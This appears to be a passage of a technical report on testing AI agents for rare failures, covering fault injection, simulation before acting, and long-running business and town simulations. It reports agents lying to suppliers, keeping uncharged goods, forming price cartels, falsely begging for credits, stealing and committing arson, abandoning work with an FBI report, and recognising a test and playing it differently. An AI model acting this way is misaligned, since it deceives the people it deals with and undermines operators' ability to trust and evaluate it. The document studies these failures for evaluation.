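An injected fault can easily differ from the intended one. The camera delay was supposed to have three levels of severity, up to 1.5 seconds, but the simulator had only half a second of images stored at that point, so all three levels were the same. The grip at first slipped every time, whatever probability Joy set, because the program drew a random number at each of 240 steps per second, and even a 2% chance per step becomes a 99% chance within a second. The final version draws once per lift.

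The same design would work for the shop. If a simple script that follows the refund policy also loses orders when the payment server times out, the operator should fix the server before blaming the agent.

Another advantage of simulating faults rather than invented stories is that operators often know how common the faults are. If the agent deletes the records in 2% of runs with a disk warning, and one shop in 50 gets such a warning during the ten weeks, deletions after disk warnings add $0.02 \times 0.02$, or 4 in 10,000, to the overall failure rate.

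### Whether a scenario has a usable probability

Search and stratified sampling both require the tester to know how common the chosen situations are. In Corso and colleagues' formulation, everything the adversary controls must have a known distribution. For driving, researchers have supplied this distribution from expert knowledge. An agent's job is more open-ended than driving, so it helps to consider each thing that can vary in the shop separately.

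The frequency of machine faults is the easiest to estimate, since server logs record timeouts and hosting companies know how often disks fill up. It may even be possible to estimate how common each wording of the disk warning is, because the wording comes from a particular piece of software and the operator can find out how many shops use each version.

Kinds of situation, such as shops with mixed test orders, can also be counted, but rarer kinds require many more records. Estimating a share of 1% to within 10% of its true value takes about 10,000 shop histories, and a share of one in 1,000 takes about 100,000. Each history must also be classified correctly. If a classifier wrongly flags 1% of normal shops, a group that makes up one in 1,000 shops will appear about eleven times too common.

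The customer's messages are the hardest part of a scenario to assign probabilities to. A language model can give the probability that it would write a given message, but this may be far from the probability that a customer would. The model's probability also depends heavily on the message's length. If each token has a probability of about one in five, a complaint of 20 tokens has a probability of around $10^{-14}$ and one of 50 tokens around $10^{-35}$. Rewarding an adversary for likely messages would therefore favour the short complaint by a factor of $10^{21}$, even if customers send both equally often. The tester needs the total probability of all messages that have the same effect on the agent, but nobody has a list of those messages.

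A tester can partly avoid this problem by having one language model play ordinary customers and another play difficult ones. The ratio of the two models' probabilities for a conversation is then an exact importance weight, at least for short conversations, where the weights stay manageable. But the resulting rate is for simulated ordinary customers, and it applies to real customers only as far as the simulated ones resemble them.

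The most workable plan for the shop is probably a mixture of methods. The operator measures how common the main kinds of shop and fault are, divides the runs among them by Neyman allocation, and has a language model fill in the details within each group. The operator would have to prompt the model for typical customers in each group. Prompting it for difficult ones, as Petri and Bloom in effect do, will make the estimate for every group too high.

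Testers do not need to assign probabilities to situations that the agent creates for itself, because the agent's behaviour in the simulation determines how often they occur. This applies to a misleading note written in week one, for example, if the simulation starts that week and runs long enough for the note to matter.

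## Experiments with agents that simulate their plans before acting

An operator must choose test scenarios before deployment and will miss some. An agent that simulates its own plan can cover some of these, because it starts the simulation from its current situation, even if its own actions created that situation. Researchers have built such agents mainly to complete more tasks, so their experiments measure success rates. None of the experiments below measures how often a simulation prevents a rare disaster, but several show where such a check would fail.

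### From candidate actions to a decision

Most of these agents repeat the same loop:

1. The agent looks at the current state and proposes several candidate actions.
2. A world model predicts what each action would lead to. To look several steps ahead, it also has to guess what the agent would do next.
3. A judge, usually another call to a language model, scores the predicted states by how far they advance the task.
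4. The agent carries out one of the actions, or goes back to step 1 for better candidates.
5. It observes the real result and starts again from there.

Because of step 5, each round of predictions starts from the real state, so errors do not accumulate across rounds. This does not help if the agent has already taken an irreversible action.

An agent can use the predictions to rank its candidates or to reject them. Ranking means carrying out the candidate with the best predicted future:

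$$a^* = \arg\max_{a^{(j)}} R\big(\hat\tau^{(j)}, g\big),$$

where $\hat\tau^{(j)}$ is the predicted run after candidate $a^{(j)}$, $g$ is the goal and $R$ the score. This rule always returns an action, however bad the predictions are. A veto adds a threshold $\theta$ and lets an action through only if it scores at least $\theta$. Otherwise the agent has to propose something else, stop, or ask a person. If all the shop agent's candidates are deletion commands with too broad a filter, ranking will pick one of them, whereas a veto may stop them all.

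Both uses depend on what the score measures. A judge that scores progress towards freeing disk space could give the highest score to the command that deletes every order, because that command frees the most space.

### Systems for websites, desktops and tools

WebDreamer (2024) was an early web agent that simulated its plans before acting. A language model describes what each candidate action would do, a judge scores the descriptions, and the agent takes the highest-scoring action.

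In *R-WoM*, Mei, Guo and colleagues (2025) first tested how well language models predict the results of actions. Given a web page and an action, three models picked the true next page from two options 77% to 86% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When the models wrote a plan for a whole task, only 50% to 65% of the plans agreed with the software's documentation. Giving the models the relevant tutorial raised that share to between 85% and 95%, though on a small sample of 40 tasks.

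Their system therefore retrieves tutorials for the task and gives them to the world model. The world model generates one chain of predicted states for each candidate action, and the judge ranks the chains against each other instead of scoring each separately.

*World-Model-Augmented Web Agents with Action Correction* (Shen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a web agent, WAC, with a form of veto over its actions. WAC predicts one step ahead for each candidate action, and a judge scores each prediction 0 for failure, 0.5 for partial completion of the task or 1 for completion. If no candidate reaches the threshold, the agent receives the judge's reasons and proposes new actions. After a fixed number of attempts, WAC carries out the best-scoring action it has found, even if that action is below the threshold. This makes sense for an agent that would otherwise get stuck on a shopping site, but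 an operator who fears an irreversible deletion would want the agent to stop instead.

The table gives the share of tasks completed. The R-WoM results are for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the WAC results for Qwen3-VL-Plus.

| Test | No simulation | WebDreamer | New system |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-WoM on OSWorld tasks | 28.5% | 31.2% | 38.5% |
| R-WoM on WebArena tasks | 28.9% | 31.9% | 34.6% |
| WAC on VisualWebArena | 22.7% | 22.7% | 24.5% |
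| WAC on Online-Mind2Web | 12.7% | 14.7% | 16.0% |

For the R-WoM results in the table, Mei and colleagues used only tasks that had tutorials, about a quarter of OSWorld and just over a third of WebArena's task templates. On WebArena, an agent that read the tutorials without simulating reached 32.8%, so the tutorials alone could account for about two-thirds of the gain over the plain agent. On OSWorld, the tutorials alone did not help, so the gain there is better evidence that simulation helps.

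WAC completed about four more tasks than the next-best method on each benchmark, out of 233 and 300. To see which parts of the system helped, Shen and colleagues added them one at a time on 56 tasks. The success rate rose from 32.1% for WebDreamer to 33.9% with the veto, and to 35.7% when the system also used the world model to help choose which actions to propose, a gain of one task each time. The gain over an agent without simulation was larger with another model, GLM-4.5v, whose success rate rose from 21.4% to 37.5% on the same kind of task, though WebDreamer alone produced most of that gain.

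WebDreamer did best when it predicted two steps ahead, and R-WoM when it predicted about three. Beyond that, the accumulating prediction error outweighed the benefit of looking further ahead. When the shop agent writes a note in week one and acts on it in week seven, the two events are separated by far more steps than this.

Simulation can also use many more tokens. On OSWorld with Claude 4.5 Sonnet, the plain agent read 29 million tokens, WebDreamer 205 million and R-WoM 69 million. A version of R-WoM that simulates about 84% less often read only 32 million and still completed 66.4% of the tasks, compared with 67.8% for the full version and 59.1% for the plain agent. Under its instructions, the agent should propose more than one action only when it is stuck or an earlier action has failed. When it proposes only one, it skips the simulation because there is nothing to rank. This would be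 a bad way to save tokens in the shop, because an agent that has misunderstood which orders are tests may be quite sure of its deletion command and run it without simulating it.

### Planning the whole job in advance

An agent can also simulate a sequence of tool calls before making any of them. Ganapavarapu and Patel (2026) tried this in *MCP-Cosmos* with tools connected through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for linking language models to outside software. The agent proposes a call, a world model generates the reply, and the agent continues until it has a complete plan. It then carries out the plan on the real tools. In these experiments, the agent could not revise the plan if something went wrong.

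One experiment compared six versions of an agent that simulates its plans before acting with a plain agent that chooses each tool call after seeing the real reply to the previous one. A judge model scored their results on 24 tasks. With the open model gpt-oss-120b as planner, the best simulating version scored 44.8 overall and the plain agent 36.1. The simulating version chose more suitable tools and filled in their parameters more accurately, but it scored lower on fulfilling the task, at 32.8 against the plain agent's 46.8.

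With the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6 as planner, simulation no longer improved even the overall score. The plain agent scored 56.6 and the best simulating version scored 52.1, probably because later calls often depend on what earlier ones really return. For example, a refund requires the actual order number, but a world model can invent a plausible one instead.

The simulating versions did make far fewer real calls. Claude Sonnet 4.6 made about 30 calls per task without simulation and between one and eight with it, and none of the simulating versions' calls failed. Ganapavarapu and Patel propose an additional measure, Execution Quality, which rewards successful calls and penalises extra ones. When they include it in the overall score, most simulating versions beat the plain agent with either planner. Whether this adjustment is fair depends on the task, because one unnecessary refund does more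 harm than ten unnecessary searches.

With gpt-oss-120b, the plain agent used about 50,000 tokens per task, and the simulating versions used between 83,000 and 302,000. The version that used the most tokens relied on a small world model trained specifically for such tools, which was also less effective than general-purpose models in most combinations. The comparison is rough because the token totals for some versions cover only 8 to 11 of the 24 tasks. Ganapavarapu and Patel leave tools that change or destroy data to future work, so the experiment did not test the kind of call that would delete the shop's orders.

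### Agents with an exact copy of their environment

In all these systems, a disappointing result could come from errors in the world model. Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026), in *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, ruled out that explanation by giving agents a perfect simulator. At any point, an agent could try an action in a clone of its environment and see exactly what would happen, without changing the real one.

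The tasks were crossing a frozen lake without falling in, finding a place in a simulated house, moving objects with a robot arm, and Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto marked squares. A wrong push in Sokoban can make the puzzle unsolvable, so trying moves out first should be valuable. The researchers compared three modes:

- In the invisible mode, the agent did not know about the clone and acted directly.
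- In the normal mode, the instructions described the clone and left its use to the agent.
- In the forced mode, the instructions told the agent to simulate its actions before carrying them out.

The table gives each model's average over the four tasks in the invisible and normal modes.

| Model | Cases with at least one simulation | Success without the clone | Success with the clone available |
|---|---|---|---|
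| GPT-4o-mini | 27% | 27% | 22% |
| GPT-4o | 18% | 40% | 36% |
| GPT-5-mini | 61% | 41% | 43% |
| GPT-5 | 21% | 47% | 48% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 99.6% | 35% | 27% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 66% | 42% | 38% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 7% | 20% | 20% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 53% | 40% | 34% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 22% | 37% | 33% |

Six of the nine models did worse with a perfect simulator available, and performance dropped most for the model that used it most. However, GPT-5 improved from 77% to 89% on the frozen lake and from 6% to 14% in Sokoban. In the forced mode, the average success rate fell on every task, and by more than in the normal mode.

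Some models rarely or never used the clone on particular tasks. Qwen2.5-VL-72B used it in 0.3% of the navigation cases, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B never used it in Sokoban. Average usage fell below 1% only in a separate experiment, where the models answered questions about images and could ask a video generator to show, for instance, a scene from another angle. GPT-5 never used the generator, and GPT-4o used it in 0.2% of cases. Accuracy was practically the same with and without it.

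To find out why simulation did not help, the researchers had GPT-4o label the reasons in individual cases. They grouped the failures by three decisions an agent has to make: what to simulate, how to interpret the result, and when to act on it. On the four interactive tasks, deciding when to act caused the most trouble. Agents planned again after every simulation without making progress. In the image questions, agents often sent the generator a vague request, got an ambiguous picture back, and became more confused. They also tended to simulate only the answer they already favoured. Qian and colleagues recommend simulating several rival possibilities and comparing them.

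Cases with more simulations also failed more often. An agent probably simulates more when the case is hard, so this doesn't show that the simulations caused the failures. The limit on steps per run may also explain some of the failures, because in the published procedure a simulated action uses up a step just as a real one does. An agent that simulates every action first would have only half as many real actions.

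The researchers left out Claude and Gemini models because of cost. Their results describe only the nine models they tested, and newer ones may make better use of a clone.

### Testing a program before submitting it

Newer models did benefit from a simulator in *EmbedGym* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026). The agents wrote firmware, the software that runs inside devices such as thermostats and door locks. EmbedGym runs the finished program on a simulated chip connected to simulated sensors, buttons and displays. The researchers tested eight models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash, on 598 tasks at three levels of access, and graded each program with hidden tests.

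| What the agent could do | Programs that passed |
|---|---|
| Compile the program only | 79.9% |
| Also run it and read its text output | 80.8% |
| Also change the inputs and inspect the hardware | 89.1% |

Running the program without changing the inputs hardly helped, and one example shows why. A program was supposed to alternate between measuring ultraviolet and ordinary light, but a wrong setting left the sensor stuck on ordinary light. The ultraviolet reading was zero, as it would be with a working sensor indoors, so the agent concluded that the program was correct. When the agent could set the simulated ultraviolet level to 1,500 and the output was still zero, it found and corrected the fault.

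Zhao and colleagues examined the 501 runs that failed even with full access and were not the fault of the test. In 96.8% of them, the agent had run the simulator and changed inputs. In 43.1%, it overlooked a fault that was visible in its own simulator output. In another 34.9%, it tested only normal inputs, missing the unusual one that made the program fail, and in 18.8% it ran out of steps or money. The simulator was rarely the cause, since 59 of 60 programs behaved the same way on physical boards.

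The gain was also affordable. Full access to the simulator raised the average number of steps per task from 13.7 to 18.7. With that access, GPT-6 Luna passed 89.0% of the tasks at about a quarter of a cent each. This nearly matched the pass rate of Grok 4.6 without the simulator, at about 7.5 cents per task.

It is hard to say why simulation helped here and not in the experiments of Qian and colleagues, because the models and the tasks both differ. One plausible reason is that a firmware agent can repeatedly test and revise a complete program before submitting the version that counts, whereas a navigating agent has to decide at every step whether to simulate or move. Writing a deletion command for the shop resembles the firmware task, because the agent can repeatedly run the command on a copy of the database, read the result and rewrite the filter before touching the real orders.

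### Whether learning to predict improves action

If agents make poor use of a separate simulator, developers could instead train them to predict consequences themselves. Several research groups have rewarded a model when its prediction matched what happened next, and found that it then completed more tasks. *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?* (Che, Yan et al., 2026) tested whether better prediction caused the improvement.

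They trained three copies of a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, with different rewards. The first was rewarded for predicting the true next observation, the second for matching a wrong observation taken from elsewhere in the training data, and the third according to a virtual coin flip. The table gives the results in ALFWorld, a text game about household chores, when the agent could see a list of the permitted actions.

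| Training | Correct predictions | Success in one attempt | Success at least once in 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.8% | 11.5% | 56.2% |
| True observations | 57.0% | 37.3% | 83.9% |
| Wrong observations | 27.3% | 34.6% | 83.2% |
| Coin flips | 52.8% | 30.4% | 87.2% |

The model trained to predict wrong observations completed three times as many tasks as the untrained model, although its predictions were much less accurate. The model trained on true observations had a success rate less than three percentage points higher than the one trained on wrong observations. Without the list of permitted actions, the model trained on true observations succeeded in 9.0% of single attempts, compared with 14.5% for the model trained on wrong observations and 14.3% for the one trained on coin flips.

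All the trained models weighed more alternatives before acting and got stuck in repeated actions less often, whatever reward they were trained with. Che and colleagues take this as a sign that much of the benefit comes from the training process itself. They tested only models with 7 billion parameters in simple environments, and they studied training on predictions, not simulating a particular action just before taking it. Still, a higher success rate doesn't necessarily mean that an agent has become better at foreseeing the consequences of its actions.

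### What ten predicted futures can miss

Success on ordinary tasks depends mostly on an action's usual consequence, and current systems predict little beyond that. R-WoM predicts a single sequence of states for each candidate action, following instructions that refer to likely outcomes. If a command works 99% of the time and destroys the data 1% of the time, a world model that returns the most likely result will always predict that the command works, which is usually correct but gives the agent no information about the risk.

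Sampling only a few futures will probably miss a rare disaster. Even if the world model gives the disaster its true probability of 1%, the chance that ten independent samples all miss it is $0.99^{10}$, or about 90%. By the rule of three, the agent would need about 300 samples for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, and another 300 for every other candidate.

We can also work out how much such a check reduces the risk. Suppose the agent samples $n$ futures, rejects the action if any of them ends in disaster, and does something harmless instead. If the action has a probability $q$ of causing the disaster, the chance that it passes the check and then causes it is

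$$q\,(1-q)^n.$$

For $q = 1\%$ and $n = 10$, the remaining risk is 0.90%, so ten simulations remove less than a tenth of the risk. They work far better against an obviously bad action with $q = 50\%$, where the remaining risk is only 0.05%. The check is therefore good at stopping actions that usually go wrong, but it does very little to prevent rare failures.

Ranking actions by their simulated outcomes has the same weakness. Suppose a cautious action always scores 0.9, while a risky one scores 1 in 99% of futures and −100 in the other 1%. The risky action's true average is −0.01, far below the cautious action's 0.9. But an agent that averages ten sampled futures for each action will choose the risky one about 90% of the time, because about 90% of such samples contain no disaster.

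An agent could instead use the world model to find the worst plausible outcome of each action. This has the same drawback as the searches for failures in the previous section. Almost any deletion command has some imaginable bad outcome, so the agent would still need to know how probable that outcome is.

### The shop agent's deletion command

Simulating a plan before acting can catch a failure that is very rare per run, provided that the rare step happens before the check. The deletion in week seven is rare because the agent seldom writes a filter that matches every order. Once it has written one, the deletion is practically certain, and a single run on an exact copy of the database will reveal it.

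A language model that predicts the result from the text of the command will probably repeat the agent's mistake and predict that the real orders are safe. Drawing 300 predictions would not help, because the calculation above requires independent samples from the true probabilities, and these predictions would all share the same false assumption.

Even testing on an exact copy can miss failures that depend on timing. Suppose an import job runs 1% of the time and temporarily marks every order as a test while it runs. A command that deletes all test orders will look harmless on a copy made when the job isn't running, and testing on ten copies made at random times would still miss the problem about 90% of the time. Running the deletion as a transaction, which many databases allow, works better here than simulation because the deletion remains reversible until it is confirmed. Before confirming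 it, a short program can count the remaining orders and cancel the deletion if too many are gone.

The experiments also suggest that the operator, rather than the agent, should decide when to simulate and how to judge the result. Qian and colleagues found that agents often don't simulate when they could, and one version of R-WoM skips simulation when the agent is confident. The operator should therefore make simulation compulsory before irreversible commands. Compulsory simulation lowered success rates in Qian and colleagues' study, but there it applied to every action, whereas the shop agent may delete records only a few times in 1,000 actions. Because the firmware agents often overlooked plainly visible faults, the operator should use a fixed rule to judge the result. The rule must not depend on which orders the agent considers to be tests. It could, for example, forbid the deletion of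 any order with a recorded payment.

The operator can test this check separately from the agent. Suppose a search for failures finds 60 different deletion commands that would destroy real orders, and the check stops all 60. By the rule of three, it misses at most 5% of such commands, with 95% confidence. If the 60 commands resemble the ones the agent would write in real shops, the check cuts the failure rate by at least 95%.

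After deployment, the check also gives the operator information that no test before release can supply. Each time it stops a command that would have destroyed a shop's orders, the operator learns of a real failure without the shop losing its orders. If 100,000 shops each run the agent for ten weeks and the check stops 20 such commands, the agent attempts the deletion in about 2 of every 10,000 ten-week runs. If the check misses 5% of attempts, about one shop will have lost its orders.

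## Simulations of agents that run for weeks or months

Checking commands one at a time can't prevent a failure that results from many commands together. In Stockholm, an agent called Mona manages a real café for Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents by having them run businesses. After some pastries went unsold in the summer of 2026, Mona stopped ordering pastries and fresh food altogether. According to Kenh14's *Giao quán cà phê cho "sếp AI"* (2026), a Vietnamese news report, the only food left in November was a chocolate ball in a plastic wrapper, and lunchtime customers were walking out. Each cancelled order had saved money at the time, so a test lasting a few days would have recorded the savings but not the loss of customers.

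Long runs can also reveal drift from instructions. At Andon Market, a San Francisco shop owned by the same company, an agent called Luna wrote an attendance policy in April and later lost track of it. One employee was late for 17 of 23 shifts, according to News Anyway's *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (2026). Luna recommended dismissal only after the company prompted it to search its memory for existing policies.

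Some errors persist because the agent stores them, like the shop agent's note in week one that orders without a customer name are tests. Agents that share an environment also adapt to each other. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes a contest in which GPT-5.6 Sol suggested a minimum price to its rivals and soon sold below it. The simulation has to keep running to show how the rivals respond. A longer run makes a failure more likely even when the risk per step is fixed, but stored errors and adaptation can also change the risk per step.

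### Compressing time and branching from saved states

A simulated week can pass in minutes, because the simulator only has to work out what happens when the agent acts. In Vending-Bench, Andon Labs' simulation of a vending machine business, each tool call advances the clock by five minutes to five hours, and a separate tool skips to the next morning. The simulator calculates a whole day's sales at once. Most runs took five to ten hours of real time, and the longest-lasting model reached 222 simulated days. If the shop agent needs ten seconds per action, its ten weeks would take less than three hours.

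A tester can also save a checkpoint, a copy of the full state of the simulator and the agent. As in splitting, the tester can restore the checkpoint many times and let the agent continue differently each time. Each continuation is called a branch.

Branching lets a tester study late events without repeating the whole run. After one run has reached the disk warning in week seven, 50 branches of a few steps each show how the agent tends to react. The tester can also use branches to isolate a cause. If the tester removes the note about test orders from half of the branches, and the agent deletes real orders only in the branches that still have the note, then the note caused the deletions. Andon Labs did something similar when it replayed the dismissal decision from its real shop with seven different models.

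### A year with a simulated vending machine

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) gives each agent $500 and a simulated vending machine with 12 slots. The agent looks for wholesalers, orders goods by email, sets prices and pays a fee of $2 a day. GPT-4o writes the wholesalers' replies using real product data, and a formula calculates sales from price, weekday, season and weather. A run ends after 2,000 messages, or earlier if the agent fails to pay the fee for ten days in a row. The agent's score is its net worth, including unsold stock.

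Each part of the job is easy, but every model had runs that collapsed. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest average net worth over five runs, $2,218, but its net worth grew in only three of them, and its worst run ended with $476 and no sales. A person who tried the task for five hours finished with $844, less than Sonnet's average but more than at least two of its runs.

Most collapses began on the morning of a delivery date given in a confirmation email, when the agent assumed that the goods had already arrived. It sent a helper agent to fill the machine, and the helper reported an error because the goods did not arrive until later that day. Waiting a few hours would have solved the problem. Instead, one Sonnet run declared the business closed, reported the continuing $2 fee to the FBI as a financial crime and refused to continue operating. Claude 3.5 Haiku threatened a supplier with legal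 action at one second's notice. One o3-mini run started to describe its tool calls in words instead of making them, and achieved nothing in the remaining 1,300 or so messages.

The agents' inability to recover is informative, but how often they get into this trouble depends on the simulator. Every order comes with an arrival date, and an agent that checks that morning is a few hours too early. With a different delivery schedule, the same agents might have collapsed much less often.

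There is little evidence that sales stopped because of the agent's limited memory, which held only the last 30,000 tokens of its history. Backlund and Petersson compared the day this memory filled up with the day sales stopped, and found a correlation of only 0.17 across nine models. That sample is too small to settle the question, since the result is compatible with any correlation between about −0.56 and 0.75. Stronger evidence against memory as the cause is that Sonnet kept selling for an average of 51 days after its memory was full, and that GPT-4o mini did worse when it could see more of its history.

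Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* extends the run to a year, or 3,000 to 6,000 messages, and scores only the final bank balance. Suppliers may now overcharge, deliver late or go out of business, and unhappy customers demand refunds. At a 2026 conference, Andon Labs showed a slide that listed the benchmark at 2,000 turns and the other benchmarks at 175 or fewer (AI Engineer, 2026).

In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra led with an average of $15,515 ± $1,074 over five runs, ahead of Claude Opus 5 with $11,182 ± $2,094 and Claude Opus 4.7 with $10,937 ± $1,181. If the ± figures are standard deviations between runs, Astra's lead over Opus 5 is about four standard errors, which is unlikely to be chance. If they are standard errors, the lead is less than two standard errors. In either case, the order of the two Claude models could be chance. The best models use their tools at a steady rate all year, so the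 collapses seen earlier no longer determine which models rank highest.

The bank balance also doesn't show how an agent made its money. For *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Andon Labs read the agents' emails and reasoning. Claude Opus 5.5 once multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that its previous distributor had charged these amounts. GPT-6 Sol kept goods that nobody had charged it for. Agents often misremember prices in such long runs, so Andon Labs counted a false statement as a lie only if the agent could still see the true figure or its reasoning showed that it had made the number up. These examples show that such behaviour occurs, but not how often.

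In a version of the simulation where several agents compete at one location, Claude Opus 5 proposed or joined a price cartel in all six of its games. Opus 5.5 considered collusion about thirty times in four games and rejected it each time. The difference may be due to better principles in the newer model, but Opus 5.5 also faced different rivals, which could have affected its behaviour.

### Real shops

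Anthropic saw a real shop as the logical next step after Vending-Bench. In Project Vend, Anthropic and Andon Labs had Claude run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month in 2025. Anthropic told the agent, called Claudius, that it could stock more unusual items as well as office snacks.

Claudius's failures most resembled those in the simulation when it acted on false beliefs. It asked customers to send payments to an account that didn't exist. Around April 1 it claimed to be a person who would deliver orders wearing a blue blazer, and it contacted the company's security staff when people objected. Unlike the Sonnet agent that wrote to the FBI, it returned to normal work afterwards.

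Other failures depended on real customers. Employees talked Claudius into discounts and, as a joke, requested metal cubes, which it sold at a loss. The original Vending-Bench simulated customers with a formula, so they could not ask for anything. Andon Labs drew on its experience with real machines when it added refund demands and dishonest suppliers to the second version.

Agents can err by being too strict or too lenient. In the simulation, Opus 5.5 refused customers' refunds and Grok 4.7 refused most of them. In July, an employee at Andon Market opened the shop 91 minutes late, and Luna, then running on Claude Fable 5, logged it as no issue. The instructions may explain part of this contrast, because only the bank balance counts under the Vending-Bench 2 system prompt.

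People also step in at real shops. Andon Labs reports in its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) that its network of machines was still small enough for staff to monitor almost every customer interaction. At Andon Market, staff reminded Luna to look for its policy and reviewed the dismissal before carrying it out. Real shops therefore seldom show how far an agent would go if left alone, whereas in a simulation an agent can keep failing for 1,300 messages.

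Better scores in the simulation are weak evidence that an agent would run a real shop better. Futurism compared Claude Opus 4.6's simulated balance of about $8,000 with Project Vend and saw a major improvement. But the simulated machine costs $2 a day, while Andon Market pays wages and $7,500 a month in rent. Neither Andon Market nor the café had made a profit by the time of the reports.

### Ten agents in one town

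*Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku et al., 2026) places ten agents in a simulated town with more than 40 locations, live news and over 120 tools. Each agent has a profession, a diary and other long-term memories. Agents constantly lose energy and die if they run out. Recharging costs credits. Each agent starts with three credits, and the agents periodically vote on who deserves more. Any agent can propose a law, which passes with 70% approval. The rules forbid violence, theft and arson, but the agents have tools for all three.

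Researchers at the company Emergence AI ran five such worlds for 15 days each. In four of them, the same model controlled all ten agents, and the fifth used a mixture of models. The table counts only violence, theft and arson as violations.

| Population | Agents alive at the end | Share of actions that were violations | Articles added to the constitution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 0% | 32 |
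| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | 5.3% | 12 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 | 4.6% | 0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | 0.4% | 0 |
| Mixed | 3 | 0.04% to 4.2%, depending on the model | 15 |

The Claude agents look best in this table, but they cast 98% of their votes in favour of whatever was proposed, and they lied more than the others. The researchers confirmed 18 cases in which a Claude agent begged for credits, claiming to have none, when the ledger showed that it had some. A language model had flagged suspected lies in all five worlds, and the researchers checked them. In the mixed world, only 12 of the 28 flags were real deception.

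Akkil and colleagues argue that agents adopt some of the norms of those around them. A Claude agent called Kade committed no violations in 1,826 actions among other Claude agents. In the mixed world, it committed three in 4,122 actions, intimidating a Gemini agent once and stealing from it twice after that agent had burned down Kade's home. These counts alone don't establish that Kade's behaviour changed. Even at the mixed world's rate, Kade would have had a 26% chance of committing no violations in 1,826 independent actions, and all three violations came from a single quarrel.

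An agent's underlying model doesn't fully explain its behaviour in the mixed world either. Two of the three Gemini agents there committed 216 of the 237 violations, and the third committed three. The three agents had different roles and histories in the town.

### Whether the first week predicts the rest

The five worlds diverged within the first week, so Akkil and colleagues suggest that early behaviour might warn of later outcomes. An operator could then stop a bad run before it did much harm. But the Grok agents all died within that week and the recorded activity of the GPT-5-mini agents ended after seven days, so for these two worlds the first week already includes the outcome.

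In the published data, the number of early violations does not reliably indicate how many agents will survive. After one day, the classifier had flagged no violations in either the Claude or the GPT-5-mini world, but all the agents survived in one and none survived in the other. After four days, it had flagged 131 in the Gemini world, which kept all its agents, and 47 in the mixed world, which lost seven. These raw counts overstate the number of violations.

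Another measure might do better, but with only five worlds a tester can easily find one that seems to work by luck. Akkil and colleagues track 11 indicators, which give 77 possible predictors if each is measured on each of the first seven days. Even if all 77 were meaningless and independent of each other, there would be a 73% chance that at least one of them ranked the five worlds exactly as a given later outcome did, or exactly in reverse.

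The researchers ran each population several times and saw the same general pattern, but they report one representative run for each and make no statistical claims. If the choice of model largely determines how a world ends, as the similar runs may suggest, an operator who knows the model may learn nothing more about the ending from the first week. To test whether early behaviour helps predict the ending, researchers need several worlds with the same model that end differently.

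### The case for long tests and the objection to game rules

Akkil and colleagues compare ordinary agent tests to exams, with a clear task and a score within hours. They argue that such tests can't show how an agent will behave after weeks of accumulating memories and dealing with other agents. The results of the vending machine simulations partly support this. Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept selling for an average of 102 days, so most two-week tests would have ended before it stopped. Claude 3.5 Haiku stopped after eight days on average, so a short test would have been enough for that model.

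The main objection is that agents respond to the simulated world's own rules. In Emergence World, each agent is told in its prompt, in capital letters, that it will die without energy, and is urged to act. The prompt lists punching and intimidation among the ways to gain influence, though it adds that violence is criminal. The "conflict mediator" is supposed to manufacture conflict, and the "intel specialist" is supposed to take what it can. An agent that answers customers for a real company has no energy level to maintain and no reason to commit arson.

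These rules can't be the whole explanation, because every population had the same ones and the Claude agents committed no crimes. But they affect the amount of crime, and the models might rank differently under other rules. The comparison also used cheaper models instead of each developer's best. In Live Science's *AI agents resorted to crime and self-destruction to survive*, Belinda Chiera of Adelaide University describes Emergence World as a way to explore what could happen, not as a forecast, and adds that open-ended worlds make it harder to isolate causes.

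An agent may also recognise that it is in a simulation. According to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese report on a post by Andon Labs, Claude Fable 5.2 recognised Vending-Bench 2 and remembered details of the original paper, such as the formula that determines sales. When a supplier went bankrupt, it suspected a trap, and it took customer complaints for test questions. It ordered in small quantities, missed the wholesale discounts and came twelfth. A long run gives an agent more time to collect such clues, and its suspicion can affect what it does for the rest of the run. Claude Fable 5.2's low score may therefore underestimate how well it would run a business it believed was real.

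### A simulated company

Some long simulations are not survival games. In *Can LLM Agents Sustain Long-Horizon Organizational Dynamics?*, Zhu, Yue and colleagues (2026) simulated a year at a software company, with 15 agents playing a boss, managers and workers in three departments. Their system, TaskWeave, breaks the year's goals into quarterly, monthly and weekly plans. It stores the result of every task so that later tasks can build on it, and revises the plans when work falls behind.

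A judge model measured whether the goals persisted through this process by turning each plan into a checklist and using the agents' summaries to identify which items they had completed. The table shows the results for four of the six models.

| Model | Weekly items done on time | Weekly items done eventually | Monthly items done on time | Monthly items done eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 87% | 99% | 82% | 93% |
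| GPT-4o mini | 71% | 95% | 77% | 91% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 79% | 93% | 75% | 82% |
| GLM-4-Flash | 58% | 68% | no usable plans | no usable plans |

Every model with usable plans at both levels completed fewer of the monthly items. Zhu and colleagues think this is because monthly goals depend on longer chains of earlier work. They also found a form of role drift, in which weaker models gave a few workers too much of the work and left others almost idle. These models are now old, so the percentages matter less than the pattern. The method may also give an agent credit for a task it wrongly reports as finished, a weakness that would affect newer models too.

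### How many worlds it takes

A year in this company yields roughly 360 monthly checklist items per model, and a year with a vending machine yields thousands of actions. Observations from one world share its history, so they shouldn't be treated as large independent samples. For example, if a manager misunderstands the strategy in January, that can cause failures on items in every later month. Splitting has a similar problem, since ten continuations of one aircraft encounter share the same past.

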